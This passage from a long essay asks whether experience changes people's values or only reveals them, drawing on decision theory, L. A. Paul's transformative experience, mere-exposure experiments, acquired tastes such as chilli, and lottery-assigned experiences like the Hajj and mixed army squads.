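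The conditional rule implies the rule about averages for beliefs, but not for desires. So although the lottery doesn't refute the conditional rule for desires, that rule alone doesn't determine whether the boys' average liking for chess may rise. To predict that, one has to assume that what people find out doesn't depend on what they do. This assumption holds for Ines's opera, which is worth 10 or 2 to her whether or not she ever goes, but not for Mary's lottery, because buying the ticket makes winning likely.

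A chess club may be more like the lottery. If skill makes chess more absorbing, as Stigler and Becker would expect, a boy can foresee that he will value chess evenings more, even though he won't want anything new. To rule out this explanation, a researcher could ask boys beforehand how much they would value an evening of chess if they had already practiced for a year.

### Pessimism about things people avoid

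The learning theorist's best reply is that real people, unlike ideal learners, err in a predictable direction. Suppose pottery and fencing classes are each truly worth 4 to Emil, and an evening at home is worth 0. He guesses that pottery is worth 10 and fencing −2, so he tries pottery and avoids fencing.

| | Pottery | Fencing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil's guesses at the start | 10 | −2 | 4 |
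| After he has tried pottery | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| After his school makes him fence | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Like the players in the imaginary-fruit experiment, Emil corrects the guess that was too high and keeps the one that was too low, so the average falls to 1. When the school makes him fence, his valuation of fencing rises by 6 and the average returns to 4. His tastes never changed, and anyone who knew that he had been avoiding fencing could have predicted the rise.

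An ideal reasoner would have allowed for this. First impressions contain errors, and an unusually bad impression is more likely than most to be too low. So Emil should move each impression toward the average value of such classes to him. Suppose that average is 4, and that the classes' true values and his errors follow bell curves of about the same width. The best estimate is then halfway between his impression and 4, which gives 7 for pottery and 1 for fencing. Since 1 is better than an evening at home, he would try fencing too.

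Emil would still avoid a class that gave him an impression of −8, because he would estimate its value at −2, halfway between −8 and 4. But the true values of all the classes he estimates at −2 average −2, so if he were made to attend them, the pleasant and unpleasant surprises would cancel out. Once he corrects his impressions like this, avoiding things no longer makes him too pessimistic about them.

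A foreseeable rise is therefore evidence against ideal learning, but not against learning in general. This reply is strong because people plausibly do take their first impressions too seriously. But it explains only rises in liking for things people had been avoiding, and it implies that most of the rise should come early. If Emil can learn in one evening what fencing is worth to him, his opinion of it should not keep rising over the next thirty. Chess takes longer to judge than a fruit does, so a slow rise in liking is weaker evidence against learning in the case of chess.

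### Experiences that people cannot value in advance

Everything so far assumes that people can assign a numerical value to an experience before they have it. The philosopher L. A. Paul denies this for some of the most important experiences, such as becoming a parent. Her argument, as Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) set it out in *Expecting the Unexpected*, is that some choices may lead to a new kind of experience, and a person can't know what it is like until they have had it. Without knowing that, they can't rationally judge how much the experience would be worth to them, and without that judgment they can't rationally choose whether to have it.

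Paul illustrates this with Mary the colour scientist (not the lottery player), who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Before Mary leaves, she can't tell whether seeing red will bring her joy or despair. If Paul is right, the reflection principle can't be applied to such experiences, because Mary has no earlier valuation of red to compare with the average of her later ones. No shift could then be evidence for or against learning.

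Dougherty and colleagues first point out that the argument would also make it impossible to decide rationally whether to accept a first date, since anyone who accepts one has some small chance of becoming a parent as a result. They then reject the second step, because people can often judge what an experience is worth without knowing what it is like. They imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet that offers an experience almost nobody has had before. Thousands of visitors have gone in, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has excellent reason to go in, even though she has no idea what happens inside.

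Mixed reports can also be useful. If half of the people who eat durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and the other half feel slightly sick, Mary should give each outcome a 50 percent chance. And if salty, savoury foods have always revolted her, she can expect to dislike Vegemite without having tasted it. Dougherty and colleagues accept that evidence about parenthood is much messier, but that kind of uncertainty also affects choices about familiar things.

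According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's verdicts isn't choosing based on what the experience will be like for them. In her view, people make such important choices authentically only if they assign the values themselves. Even if Paul is right, this is an objection to how Mary decides and doesn't show that Mary has no reasonable estimate, which is all the reflection principle requires.

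A more damaging problem is that other people may differ from the person who is choosing. The encyclopedia describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss, with invented figures. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline pain relief call it that, a woman who plans to decline it can't rely on the first figure. Similarly, Jonas should not put much trust in reports from boys who asked to join the chess club and now love it. Reports from boys assigned to it by lottery would be much better evidence for him.

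Even those reports don't show whether the Mystery Closet gives visitors something they would always have liked or changes them so that they like what they find there, since every visitor comes out delighted either way. Paul gives an imaginary example of this, in which a vegetarian Buddhist becomes a vampire when someone bites her against her will, and then says she loves it. Her testimony shows that vampires like being vampires, but it is much less clear that it gives her human neighbours a reason to value the life more highly today. Dougherty and colleagues agree that changing preferences pose a real problem for decision theory, but they regard it as separate from the problem of not knowing what an experience is like.

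### Values about things people had never considered

Another argument that values really change starts from the limits of the human mind. Nobody is born with an idea of everything they might encounter, so people regularly come across things they have never thought about and have no attitude toward. When they form an attitude, they acquire a value they didn't have before. On this view, values are malleable, and a child doesn't already hold the political and artistic convictions they will have as an adult.

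The same child could often have developed in several directions. This is an objection to the idea that the adult's values were present all along in a hidden form, just as it is to the idea that Jonas was always disposed to like chess. A boy who can't bear to see anyone hurt may become a pacifist, or he may join the police because he thines that only force keeps violent people in check. A defender of fixed values can instead propose that something more abstract stays constant, such as a desire for less suffering or for pleasure. But nearly any change of mind is compatible with a constant desire for pleasure, so this doesn't help anyone predict whether the boy will take up poetry or jazz.

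This is a good argument that people acquire new values, but a weaker one that their fundamental preferences change. A boy who decides that force reduces violence may only have formed a new belief about how to get what he already wanted. The argument also gives no reason to expect people to value new things *more* after experiencing them.

The argument does raise a difficulty for the reflection principle, under which people should average over the opinions they might come to hold. They can't do that for possibilities that have never occurred to them, but they can make a rough allowance. If Jonas's last ten unplanned hobbies turned out to be worth an average of 3 points each, he could initially estimate the next one at 3, whatever it is. If such hobbies kept turning out better than he estimated, he could foresee the rise and should raise his estimate.

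### What choices alone can separate

Researchers often record what people choose, not how much they value each option, and choices can reverse predictably even among ideal learners. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose a snack a week in advance, and about half picked a healthy one. When the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again on the day, only about a fifth picked a healthy snack. This looks like a change in what people wanted, or at least a failure to stick to a plan.

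Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that a predictable shift in choices need not involve a change in tastes or a mistaken forecast. Suppose that on the day, people have an 80 percent chance of liking the unhealthy snack better by 1 point, and a 20 percent chance of feeling so full that they like it less by 5. In advance, the unhealthy snack is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 points compared with the healthy one, so everyone should order the healthy one. On the day, four in five will want to switch. If the options were drawing and chess instead, the share of boys who prefer chess could rise from 0 to 80 percent during the year, even with fixed tastes and perfect forecasts.

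Strack and Taubinsky consider options that lie along one scale, where each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. They prove that, when a researcher knows people's full ranking in advance, later choices rule out consistent, well-informed choosers only if people who preferred A to B beforehand then prefer B to A every time. Such complete reversals are rare. The result assumes that people's forecasts are correct on average, so Emil's pessimism about fencing would count as a failure to forecast properly, and these choices couldn't reveal that failure either.

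More detailed data don't help unless researchers also know what people learned between the two choices. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, people plan to do half of a task in the first of two periods, but when that period arrives they do 45 percent on average. These figures are consistent with any weight on future effort from 0.15 to 8.17, where 1 means that people care about both periods equally.

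Prices can help, because they show how much more people value one option than another. In the published version of the paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that researchers can detect inconsistency when people can price the alternatives. In the snack example, the average price difference is the same before and after, although most people switch. This works only if people's expectations about how useful the money will be don't change in the meantime.

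*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* examines what an observer could work out from choices alone, even with ideal data. In the standard models it starts from, preferences may change over time, but past choices only reveal them, without changing them. The paper adds feedback from choices to preferences. For example, investors watch one another trade, infer the mood of the market, and become more or less willing to take risks. The paper proves that when such feedback affects choices, no standard model can reproduce those choices.

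Choices can in principle reveal that earlier behaviour alters later preferences. But the proof compares how people with the same mix of preferences would choose under different inferences about that mix. An ordinary history of choices can't provide this comparison, because the inferences made about people's preferences always match the actual mix. The effect of earlier behaviour also depends on what people's preferences seem to be, not on what their experiences contained.

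More importantly, the theorem doesn't distinguish learning from change. The standard models include both people who are learning about a fixed taste and people whose tastes change by themselves, like boys who pick up new interests at fifteen. When someone tries a banana and then buys bananas every week, the first choice has affected the later ones only through what the person learned from it.

The paper also proves that choices can reveal, at most, how people rank their options in each state of mind and how those states follow one another. Choices therefore can't distinguish between two explanations that agree on both. If Ines starts going to the opera every month, she may have discovered that it was always worth 10 to her, or the first visit may have made it worth 10. She would buy the same tickets in either case.

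A large group of people like her would provide more evidence. Suppose a lottery decided who went, and people would pay 6 euros on average for a ticket before their first opera and 8 euros afterwards. If their money was worth the same to them throughout and they had gained no skill, either their tastes had changed or they had started out too pessimistic. The researcher could repeat the comparison in a town that had never had an opera house, where nobody could have formed a low opinion of opera by staying away.

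## Experiments on repeated exposure and acquired tastes

In hundreds of small experiments since the 1960s, psychologists have chosen at random how often a person sees a word, a face or a shape, and then asked how much the person likes it.

These experiments help to show whether Jonas would still move toward chess if the club made him miserable, as the pull rule implies, or turn against it, as the reward rule implies. Both rules imply that pleasant evenings would make him keener, so the informative experiments are those in which the content comes with nothing pleasant or with something unpleasant.

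### Words, characters and faces

Zajonc told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce foreign words. Each person saw ten Turkish-looking words on cards, for about two seconds at a time, and read them aloud. Two of the words appeared once, two appeared twice, and the others appeared 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then told them the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or good. He included two words they had never seen. Every word appeared often for some people and rarely for others, so the sound of a word could not explain the result.

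In a second experiment, people looked at Chinese-like characters without having to say anything. In a third, they looked at yearbook photographs of male students and rated how much they might like each man.

| What people saw | Average rating with no showings | Average rating after 25 showings | Items that scored higher when shown often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish-looking words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
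| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3, so the averages went from slightly bad to slightly good. This is some evidence against the idea that familiarity only removes fear, but it isn't decisive, because people may not treat the midpoint as neutral.

Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of showings, so the first few mattered most. On that curve, if a word gains 1.05 points from its first 25 showings, ten more showings after the first 1,000 would add only about 0.003 points. Zajonc uses this to explain why Amster and Glasman found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. If chess works the same way, waiting in the club room could affect Emil, provided he had hardly ever seen a chessboard, but it would have almost no effect on a boy whose father plays every evening.

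Zajonc also measured how strongly people's skin reacted to each word, a sign of arousal. The reactions weakened with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight showings. This fits his view that new things put people on their guard. But the ratings seem to have kept rising up to 25 showings, so fading arousal probably doesn't fully explain the rise.

We can learn little about what a person values from their guess about what a word means. Becknell, Wilson and Baird tested something closer to a real choice. They showed women nonsense syllables between one and ten times, then offered them boxes of stockings with the syllables as brand names. The women tended to choose the brand they had seen more often, but this preference doesn't show that they came to care more about stockings.

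### How large and how reliable the effect is

In *Exposure and Affect*, Bornstein (1989) pooled the experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's paper. Across 208 of them, the average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, equivalent to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. The effect was larger when each showing was brief, and smaller for paintings and drawings than for other things. Liking usually peaked within 10 to 20 showings.

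In 2017, Montoya and co-workers fitted 268 curves to data from 81 articles. On average, liking rose with repeated exposure and then fell, forming an upside-down U. They found this pattern for every kind of visual material but not for sounds. Zajonc's logarithmic curve never turns down, so it describes only the early part of the process. The pull rule has the same problem, because under it people only ever move closer to the content.

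A pooled average will be too high if researchers leave failed experiments unpublished. Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, lists several failures to find the effect and suspects there are more that were never published.

Young (2022), *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, describes four experiments by Jason Chow and co-workers in which seeing faces repeatedly made no difference to how much people liked them. The researchers had hoped to help new residents of care homes settle in by showing them photographs of the people there. In each experiment, 50 younger and 50 older adults saw 24 faces, some more often than others. After a break of five to ten minutes, they rated these faces and 24 new ones. The researchers counted the results as substantial evidence against an effect, not just a failure to detect one. The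 ratings were sensitive enough to show that both age groups preferred younger faces.

Chow's team suggests that people may be reluctant to say they would dislike someone because of their face, but willing to say they dislike a song. The team also mentions that many effects in psychology and medicine have shrunk as researchers gathered more data. Either explanation could be right. Zajonc also got his least consistent result with faces.

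*Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) reports two experiments showing that the effect can be inconsistent even with the kinds of material Zajonc favoured. In both, people rated how much they liked Turkish words, Chinese characters and pieces of an abstract painting on a scale from −3 to 3. In the first, with 100 people, average liking was −0.28 for items they had not seen, 0.05 after three showings and 0.30 after nine. In the second, with 105 people, it rose only from 0.07 to 0.18, a difference that chance could easily produce.

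Overall, the evidence still suggests that repeated exposure has a modest effect on how people rate unfamiliar, harmless things, though the effect is in doubt for faces.

### Whether a thing has to stand out

Mrkva and Van Boven think that repetition works mostly by making a thing stand out from its surroundings. They compared ratings of Chinese characters that earlier researchers had shown people nine times. The average rating of these characters was 0.77 when the other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when the others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when the others appeared 243 times.

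Those figures come from separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways, so Mrkva and Van Boven ran a controlled version. Some people saw images 9, 3 or 1 times, and others saw them 9, 18 or 27 times. Images shown nine times were more popular in the slideshow where nine was the highest number than in the one where it was the lowest. The total number of showings had no significant effect of its own.

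This result matters for the boldest claim, which compares people who had an experience with people who didn't. Most exposure experiments instead compare two things that the same person saw more or less often. If only relative exposure matters, a person can come to prefer the word they saw most without liking words any more than other people do. A year at the club would then make the boys value chess more only to the extent that chess displaced other things in their lives.

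This is consistent with the pull rule, under which each evening of chess lowered Ines's weight on music and each evening of music would likewise lower her weight on chess. The counting rule from active inference also makes a thing's appeal depend on how often everything else appeared. A rule that adds a fixed amount for each showing would be harder to reconcile with this.

Part of Mrkva and Van Boven's second experiment gives some support to the reward account. They asked each person to press a key whenever a particular image, chosen at random, appeared. People rated these target images at 0.69 on average and the others at 0.04. That difference of 0.65 is about six times the difference between images shown nine times and images never shown in the same experiment. The researchers think searching for an image makes it stand out, but they concede that finding a target may also feel rewarding.

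### Things people disliked at the start

Ines is a harder test than Emil because she already dislikes chess. Repeated evenings of chess should lead her to like it under the pull rule, but to dislike it more under biased assimilation.

Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, tested the effect of repeated exposure when people have a reason to think badly of what they see. They showed 96 women students portraits of Chinese men, up to 25 times each. Half heard that the men were famous scholars and scientists, and half heard that the men had committed serious crimes. In each half, some women heard this only in the instructions, while the rest also heard a man's field or crime, such as "botany" or "arson", every time his portrait appeared.

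Women who believed the men were criminals gave them lower ratings overall. But when the women had heard about the crimes only in the instructions, their ratings of the men rose with repetition about as fast as the ratings of the supposed scholars. Biased assimilation would have made the two sets of ratings diverge.

When the crime accompanied every showing, the rise disappeared. Ratings of the men's goodness and honesty fell, and liking stayed roughly flat, but ratings of how handsome they were rose as usual.

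These results suggest that repeated exposure alone can raise people's ratings, and that pairing each showing with something bad can cancel or reverse the rise. Part of the reversal may have been ordinary learning, though. A woman who hears "arson" 25 times with the same face will remember which man was the arsonist. If she already disapproved of arson, her low opinion of his honesty is a derived preference. His crime is not evidence about his looks, which may be why the ratings for handsomeness were unaffected.

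The dislike in this experiment was also mild, and it came from a label. When people dislike how something looks, repeated exposure has sometimes increased the dislike. Brickman and co-workers found that abstract paintings people didn't care for at first became less popular with more showings, though the drop was only marginally significant. In *The effects of exposure to attractive and unattractive infant faces*, liking for the unattractive faces declined over 25 showings. The conference poster *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli* (Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran, 2019) reports a similar result for images that people saw too briefly to notice.

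Zajonc and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which ratings of liked and disliked abstract paintings changed in parallel with repeated exposure. The findings therefore conflict, and the claim that exposure increases liking even among people who start out hostile has much weaker support than the claim that it does so on average.

A defender of mere exposure can reply that each look at an ugly picture is a small punishment, as with the trains and the dishes. But if a thing's own unpleasantness counts as punishment, the reward rule already describes what happens when people are repeatedly exposed to things they dislike, and mere exposure applies only to things they feel indifferent about.

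Mrkva and Van Boven offer another way to reconcile the results. In their first experiment, repetition made ratings more extreme as well as more favourable. If repetition added 0.3 points to every rating and also pushed each one 0.3 points further from neutral, a rating of +1 would rise to 1.6, while a rating of −1 would stay the same because the two changes cancel. If the push away from neutral were a little stronger, dislike would deepen. After attending the club, Carla, who likes chess, would like it more, and Ines, who dislikes it, would feel the same or dislike it slightly more, but their average rating would still rise.

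Experiments that pair exposure with something pleasant or unpleasant can show more directly what reward contributes. *Novel Stimuli are Negative Stimuli* tested 48 people, who first saw faces with happy, neutral or negative expressions. Later, they rated some of the same faces, now all with neutral expressions, along with new ones. They liked the faces that had been happy best, followed by those that had been neutral. They liked the faces that had been negative no more than the new ones. Seeing a face before seems to have increased liking about as much as a negative expression reduced it.

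However, people's feelings about a situation don't always carry over to what they encounter in it. Zajonc and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson, who showed people pictures up to 50 times while they sat on uncomfortable stools in closed cubicles that smelled of formaldehyde and were as hot as 32°C. The discomfort did not make them dislike the pictures they saw most. In a study by Saegert, Swap and Zajonc, people came to like others more with repeated contact, even when they always met them in unpleasant circumstances.

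Turner's idea that credit goes to what a person is thinking about explains the result better than the idea that brains blame whatever is present during discomfort. If the second idea were right, people's liking should have dropped most for the pictures they saw most often. Someone on a bad stool in a hot cubicle presumably blames the stool and the heat. A constant discomfort also gives people no reason to blame one picture more than another. By this reasoning, a cold room would not turn Emil against chess, but a boy who teased him about not knowing the game might.

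### When people notice the repetition

Because nobody knows how often people have already seen an ordinary product, Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield (2013), in *The mere exposure effect for consumer products*, used pictures of invented but plausible products, such as a smoke filter, whose proportions varied. Curmei and colleagues report that each extra showing raised a shape's attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the experimenters drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

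The pull rule and the counting rule can't explain this difference, because both depend only on what people see. The ease account explains it well, as it did the background music experiment. On this account, much of the original 0.2 points came from people mistaking the source of a pleasant feeling, and they corrected the mistake when they had the chance. A real change in what they valued should have remained after the hint.

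A rival explanation is that familiarity works by making things seem safe, so telling people that a product is strange could revive their wariness. Another problem for the ease account is that it implies exposure should work best when people don't notice it, but Mrkva and Van Boven cite several later studies in which the effect was smaller or absent when people were unaware of what they had seen. In one, by Stafford and Grimes, more than 200 people judged unfamiliar company logos. They preferred the ones they had seen before, especially when they recognised them. Perhaps exposure has more effect when people remember a thing and less when they attend to its strangeness. In any case, people judged how attractive a shape looked at that moment, and nobody asked whether they would miss the smoke filter if it disappeared.

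### Vegetables, coffee and chilli

Tastes in food last longer and matter more to people. Zajonc noticed that American high-school students' liking for seven vegetables closely matched how much of each farmers grew, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Corn and potatoes were at the top, and cauliflower and broccoli at the bottom. But farmers may grow more of a vegetable because people like it, as he pointed out about roses.

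Randomised trials avoid this problem. In a British trial from 2003, Jane Wardle and colleagues divided the parents of 156 children aged two to six into three groups. One group offered their child a taste of the same vegetable every day for two weeks, another received nutritional advice, and the third did neither. The children in the tasting group came to like the vegetable more, and eat more of it, than the other children did. The trial is closer to Jonas's case than any slideshow is, because chance decided which children got the experience and the researchers compared them with children who didn't.

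The children may still have been responding to a full stomach or an approving parent. Samantha Caton and co-workers tested part of this in 2013 by giving 72 preschool children ten servings of artichoke purée, either plain, sweetened, or with extra calories. If the sugar or energy had been rewarding the children for eating, those given plain purée should have increased their intake least. But all three groups increased their intake of plain purée by about the same amount, and the increase was still there five weeks later.

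This result favours familiarity over added reward, though even plain purée contains some energy and usually comes with an adult's attention. It fits the safety account especially well, because a small child has good reason to distrust a new food until a few mouthfuls have done no harm. If that is all that happened, the children learned that artichoke is safe, and they came to prefer it because they already wanted to avoid getting ill. They may also have found out that they liked it, though if their taste was fixed and one bite could reveal it, they would not have needed ten servings.

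In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish acquired tastes of this sort from acquired instrumental behaviour, where someone has only learned that an unpleasant activity leads to something they want. In their example, a person who drinks coffee for the caffeine, or to fit in with friends, may dislike the taste as much as ever. Someone who has acquired the taste would happily drink good decaffeinated coffee by themselves. Chapman and Gneezy propose a test much like Jonas's pill, using a magic button that delivers the outcome without the activity.

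A habit that people keep for its effects can become a taste in several ways. People may stop noticing the bitterness of coffee after enough cups, as they stop noticing a smell in a room. They may also come to enjoy the bitterness because caffeine has often followed it. The first process removes an obstacle but adds nothing new to what the person wants. The second changes how the taste itself feels, in a direction determined by the reward.

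Chilli is the most informative case because beginners find the burn painful. Rozin and Schiller (1980) studied how people in Mexico and the United States came to like it. Young children in a Mexican village rejected chilli, but most came to enjoy it over several years of family meals. Regular eaters said they liked the burn itself, and they were only slightly less sensitive to it than other people, so dulled senses could not explain the change.

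The discovery account can't easily explain this change. The children learned what chilli felt like from their first mouthful, and they disliked it. Later they had much the same sensation and enjoyed it. The new preference also doesn't seem to follow from an older one, since people who like the burn enjoy it for itself rather than putting up with it to get something else. This looks like a change in a fundamental preference, and the children did not choose to grow up in a village where everyone ate chilli.

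Exposure alone probably doesn't explain why people come to like chilli. Rozin and co-workers fed rats chilli-flavoured food for months and had very little success getting them to prefer it. Children eat chilli with food they like and with people they admire, and they learn that the alarming sensation is harmless. Any of these could supply the reward that the rats lacked. Since nobody assigned chilli to some children and withheld it from others, the study can't show which of them matters.

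Learned aversions show that an unpleasant result can outweigh the effect of exposure to a food. Chapman and Gneezy note that people and animals that feel sick after an unusual taste avoid it long afterwards. In 1978, Ilene Bernstein reported an experiment with children having chemotherapy. Some ate an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before a treatment that causes nausea. When later given a choice, they were much less likely to pick that ice cream than children who had eaten it without such a treatment.

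Both groups ate the same ice cream, and only what followed it differed. If taste alone mattered, both should have come to like it more. Adult patients can develop an aversion to a food even when they know that the drug made them sick, so the aversion isn't a sensible conclusion from evidence either. Like the death in the bereavement letter, the nausea causes the dislike without being a reason for it.

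### Boredom and satiation

Pleasant things can also lose their appeal through repetition alone. Zajonc mentions a study by Alpert in which listeners at first found some unfamiliar rhythms unpleasant, then liked them more, and finally became indifferent. In *Mere exposure effect*, Bornstein and Craver-Lemley treat boredom as a general limit on the effect of exposure.

Enjoyment can fall quickly. Curmei and colleagues collect several examples, all measured on 100-point scales. People's enjoyment of a song dropped by 15 points between the ten-second and one-minute marks. Their happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Students who chose a sticker and put it on something they used every day were 4.5 points less happy with the sticker three days later.

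The learning-progress account predicts this kind of decline, since people soon learn all they can from something simple. The ease account alone predicts the opposite, because a song should be easier to follow after a minute than after ten seconds. Brielmann and Dayan's theory, which adds the two, can produce a rise followed by a fall.

Someone can be tired of a song by the end of an afternoon and still count it among their favourites, so a fall in enjoyment is not always a fall in value. To find out whether the value has fallen too, a researcher has to ask again later. Bornstein found that people tended to like the repeated thing more when there was a longer delay between exposure and rating. One likely reason is that boredom fades sooner than familiarity does.

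Boredom may also explain one result in Zajonc and colleagues' experiments. After 86 slides of Chinese faces, the women saw a single photograph of a white American student, as practice for the rating scales. Although they had never seen him before, they rated him as better, more handsome and more honest than any of the others, including the supposed scientists. The researchers suggest that the women were either prejudiced or relieved to see something new.

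The timing of the questions therefore matters as much for a chess club as for a slideshow. Boys surveyed on the last evening of a long year may be sick of chess and rate it low, but be glad to play again in August. Most exposure experiments measure liking within minutes of the last showing, when boredom is highest and it is too early to tell whether the liking will last.

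## Experiences assigned by lottery, draft or payment

Coming to like a Turkish-looking word a little more after 25 showings is a much smaller change than coming to care about a religion or a political cause. Some researchers have studied more substantial experiences, where chance decided who went on a pilgrimage, who shared a room with whom or who got money to trade shares.

### How to read such a study

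Some people assigned an experience by lottery don't take part, and some who weren't assigned it do. Suppose a school draws names for the chess club, but 30 percent of the boys drawn never attend and 20 percent of the other boys attend anyway. At the end of the year, the boys drawn rate chess 0.05 points higher than the other boys, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A researcher should compare all the boys whose names the school drew with all those whose names it didn't, whether or not they attended. Comparing boys who attended with boys who stayed away would bring back self-selection, because keen boys sneak in and hostile boys play truant.

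The gap of 0.05 is smaller than the club's effect on the people who came because of the draw. The draw made no difference to the 30 percent who would never come or the 20 percent who would come anyway, so the gap must come from the other half. The club therefore raised their liking by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10. In general, researchers divide the gap in the outcome by the gap in attendance, which here is 70 − 20 = 50 percentage points.

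This works only if the draw affects opinions of chess solely by getting boys to attend. If losing the draw disappointed some boys and made them think less of chess, that would account for some of the gap. The 0.10 also applies only to boys whose attendance depended on the draw. It excludes boys so hostile to chess that they wouldn't attend even if they won, and they matter a great deal to the claim that experience changes what people value regardless of what they valued before.

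### Pilgrims and recruits

*Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer, 2009) used the lottery by which Pakistan allocates most of its government visas for the pilgrimage to Mecca. Nearly 135,000 people entered for the pilgrimage of January 2006, and 59 percent won. Five to eight months after the pilgrimage, the researchers interviewed 1,605 Sunni applicants in Punjab province. Ninety-nine percent of the winners had gone, but so had 11 percent of the losers, mostly through private tour operators or special quotas. The researchers therefore in effect divided each gap between winners and losers by 0.88, the difference between those two shares.

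The pilgrims' practices and opinions had shifted toward what they encountered in Mecca. An index of practices that Muslims share worldwide, such as prayer and fasting, rose by 0.16 standard deviations. The share who regularly fasted outside the obligatory month of Ramadan nearly doubled, to about 9 percent. Practices particular to South Asia, such as using amulets, declined. Pilgrims' opinions of Indonesians, the largest group of pilgrims from outside Saudi Arabia, improved by 0.32 standard deviations. One older woman recalled that an Indonesian pilgrim had given her Vicks VapoRub when she had the flu. Opinions of Europeans didn't change.

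Some of the pilgrims' views also changed about things they had not encountered on the Hajj. They became 22 percent more likely to say that people of different religions are equal, although non-Muslims may not attend. The share who called Osama bin Laden's goals incorrect rose from 6.8 to 13.1 percent. These changes would not be expected if an experience led people to place more value only on what it contained.

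Clingingsmith and colleagues suggest that pilgrims may converge on the views of the average pilgrim. They found that the Hajj made Pakistanis more favourable to girls' education and to women working, and they note that it might make pilgrims from more liberal countries more conservative. The pull rule implies the same effect, which a study of Indonesian pilgrims could test.

New information could explain much of the change. The pilgrims didn't know more formal doctrine than the losers did, but they knew more about how Islamic schools of thought differ and about the position of women in Islam. Those who travelled in small parties, and so could mix more with foreigners, learned more about some of these things. A Pakistani woman who sees a devout Indonesian woman deal with her husband as an equal may conclude that her religion allows it. Her new opinion is then a derived preference, because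 she always wanted to live as a good Muslim and has learned what that permits. The pilgrims also didn't turn against unequal inheritance, which Islamic law prescribes, and this fits the explanation. It is harder to see what new fact would make someone fast more often, since most applicants presumably already knew that extra fasting was good.

These results don't fit easily with a simple account in which people come to value what they find rewarding. The Hajj is exhausting, and pilgrims reported serious injury or illness about twice as often as people who stayed at home. Female pilgrims, but not male pilgrims, also reported more distress in the month before the interview, yet the attitudes of both moved in much the same direction. But the survey measured feelings months after the pilgrimage, and many pilgrims describe it as the most important religious event of their lives, so they may have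 found it deeply rewarding at the time.

The Hajj study is weak evidence about people who start out indifferent. Each trip cost about 2,000 dollars, and the typical applicant had saved for more than four years. These applicants resemble Carla, who liked chess before the school sent her to the club. But they had presumably saved to worship, not to improve their opinion of Indonesians or girls' schooling, so at least part of the shift was in opinions they hadn't set out to change.

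In *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021) arranged for the Norwegian army to randomly assign women to some squads and not others during the eight weeks of boot camp. A squad usually has six members, who train together all day and sleep in the same room. Most of the men were willing to serve, but they didn't choose whether to live with women.

By the end of boot camp, 52 percent of the men in all-male squads thought mixed teams perform at least as well as single-sex ones, and the share was 14 percentage points higher among men who had lived with women. In all-male squads, 66 percent of men said that men and women should share housework equally, and men who had lived with women were 8 points more likely to say so. They were also 14 points less likely to disown feminine traits completely. These shifts closed 31 to 46 percent of the gap between men's and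 women's average attitudes, though some men may have moved the other way.

On the question about teams, men in the all-male squads came to think worse of mixed teams during boot camp. Living with women prevented this decline among men in the mixed squads. Surveying only the mixed squads before and after boot camp would have missed most of this effect.

Straight after boot camp, the men from mixed squads went into military jobs where the share of women was 22 percent higher than in the other men's jobs. Six months into their service, after the army had moved them into new squads, they had the same attitudes as everyone else. In later years they were no more likely than the other men to study or work alongside women.

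The shift in the men's views on how well mixed teams perform could be learning, since watching a woman carry a heavy pack is evidence on that question. Their views about housework are hard to derive from anything they saw in a barracks. Both shifts also faded after the men changed rooms, and people don't normally unlearn a fact for that reason. The men seem instead to have been pulled toward whatever was around them and to have drifted back once it was gone. The fading also fits Pope and Turner's idea that values are strongest in situations like the ones that formed them.

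Other studies of contact between groups have had mixed results. Dahl and colleagues cite Carrell, Hoekstra and West, who found in another military setting that contact with black students reduced racial bias and made people more likely to room with a black student the following year. Clingingsmith and colleagues cite Fisman and co-workers, who found that people who had grown up around another race were less likely to prefer a partner of that race, though their childhood surroundings were not randomly assigned.

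### Shares and the other side's news

A month and a half before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo randomly divided 1,345 Jewish voters into a control group and a group that could trade shares for up to seven weeks (*Valuing Peace*, 2019). The traders received shares, or vouchers for buying them, worth about $50 or $100. Some had Israeli shares and others Palestinian ones. Each week they could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holdings, and anyone who didn't enter a decision lost that tenth.

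In the control group, 24.8 percent voted for left-wing parties, which in Israel mainly means parties that favour peace talks with the Palestinians. Among people who were offered the chance to trade, 30.9 percent did. The difference was 5.9 percentage points after adjusting for earlier votes and other characteristics. Of the 1,036 people with an offer, 840 (81 percent) accepted it, and nobody in the control group could trade, so the effect on those who traded was 5.9 / 0.81, or about 7.3 points.

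Hardly any participants connected the trading study with the election, so they are unlikely to have voted to please the researchers. The political questions came in separate surveys, and when the researchers asked at the end what someone could learn from the trading study, only one person mentioned the election. A third of the traders had to cash in their shares before election day, and their votes shifted at least as much as the other traders' votes did, so people weren't simply voting to protect their shares.

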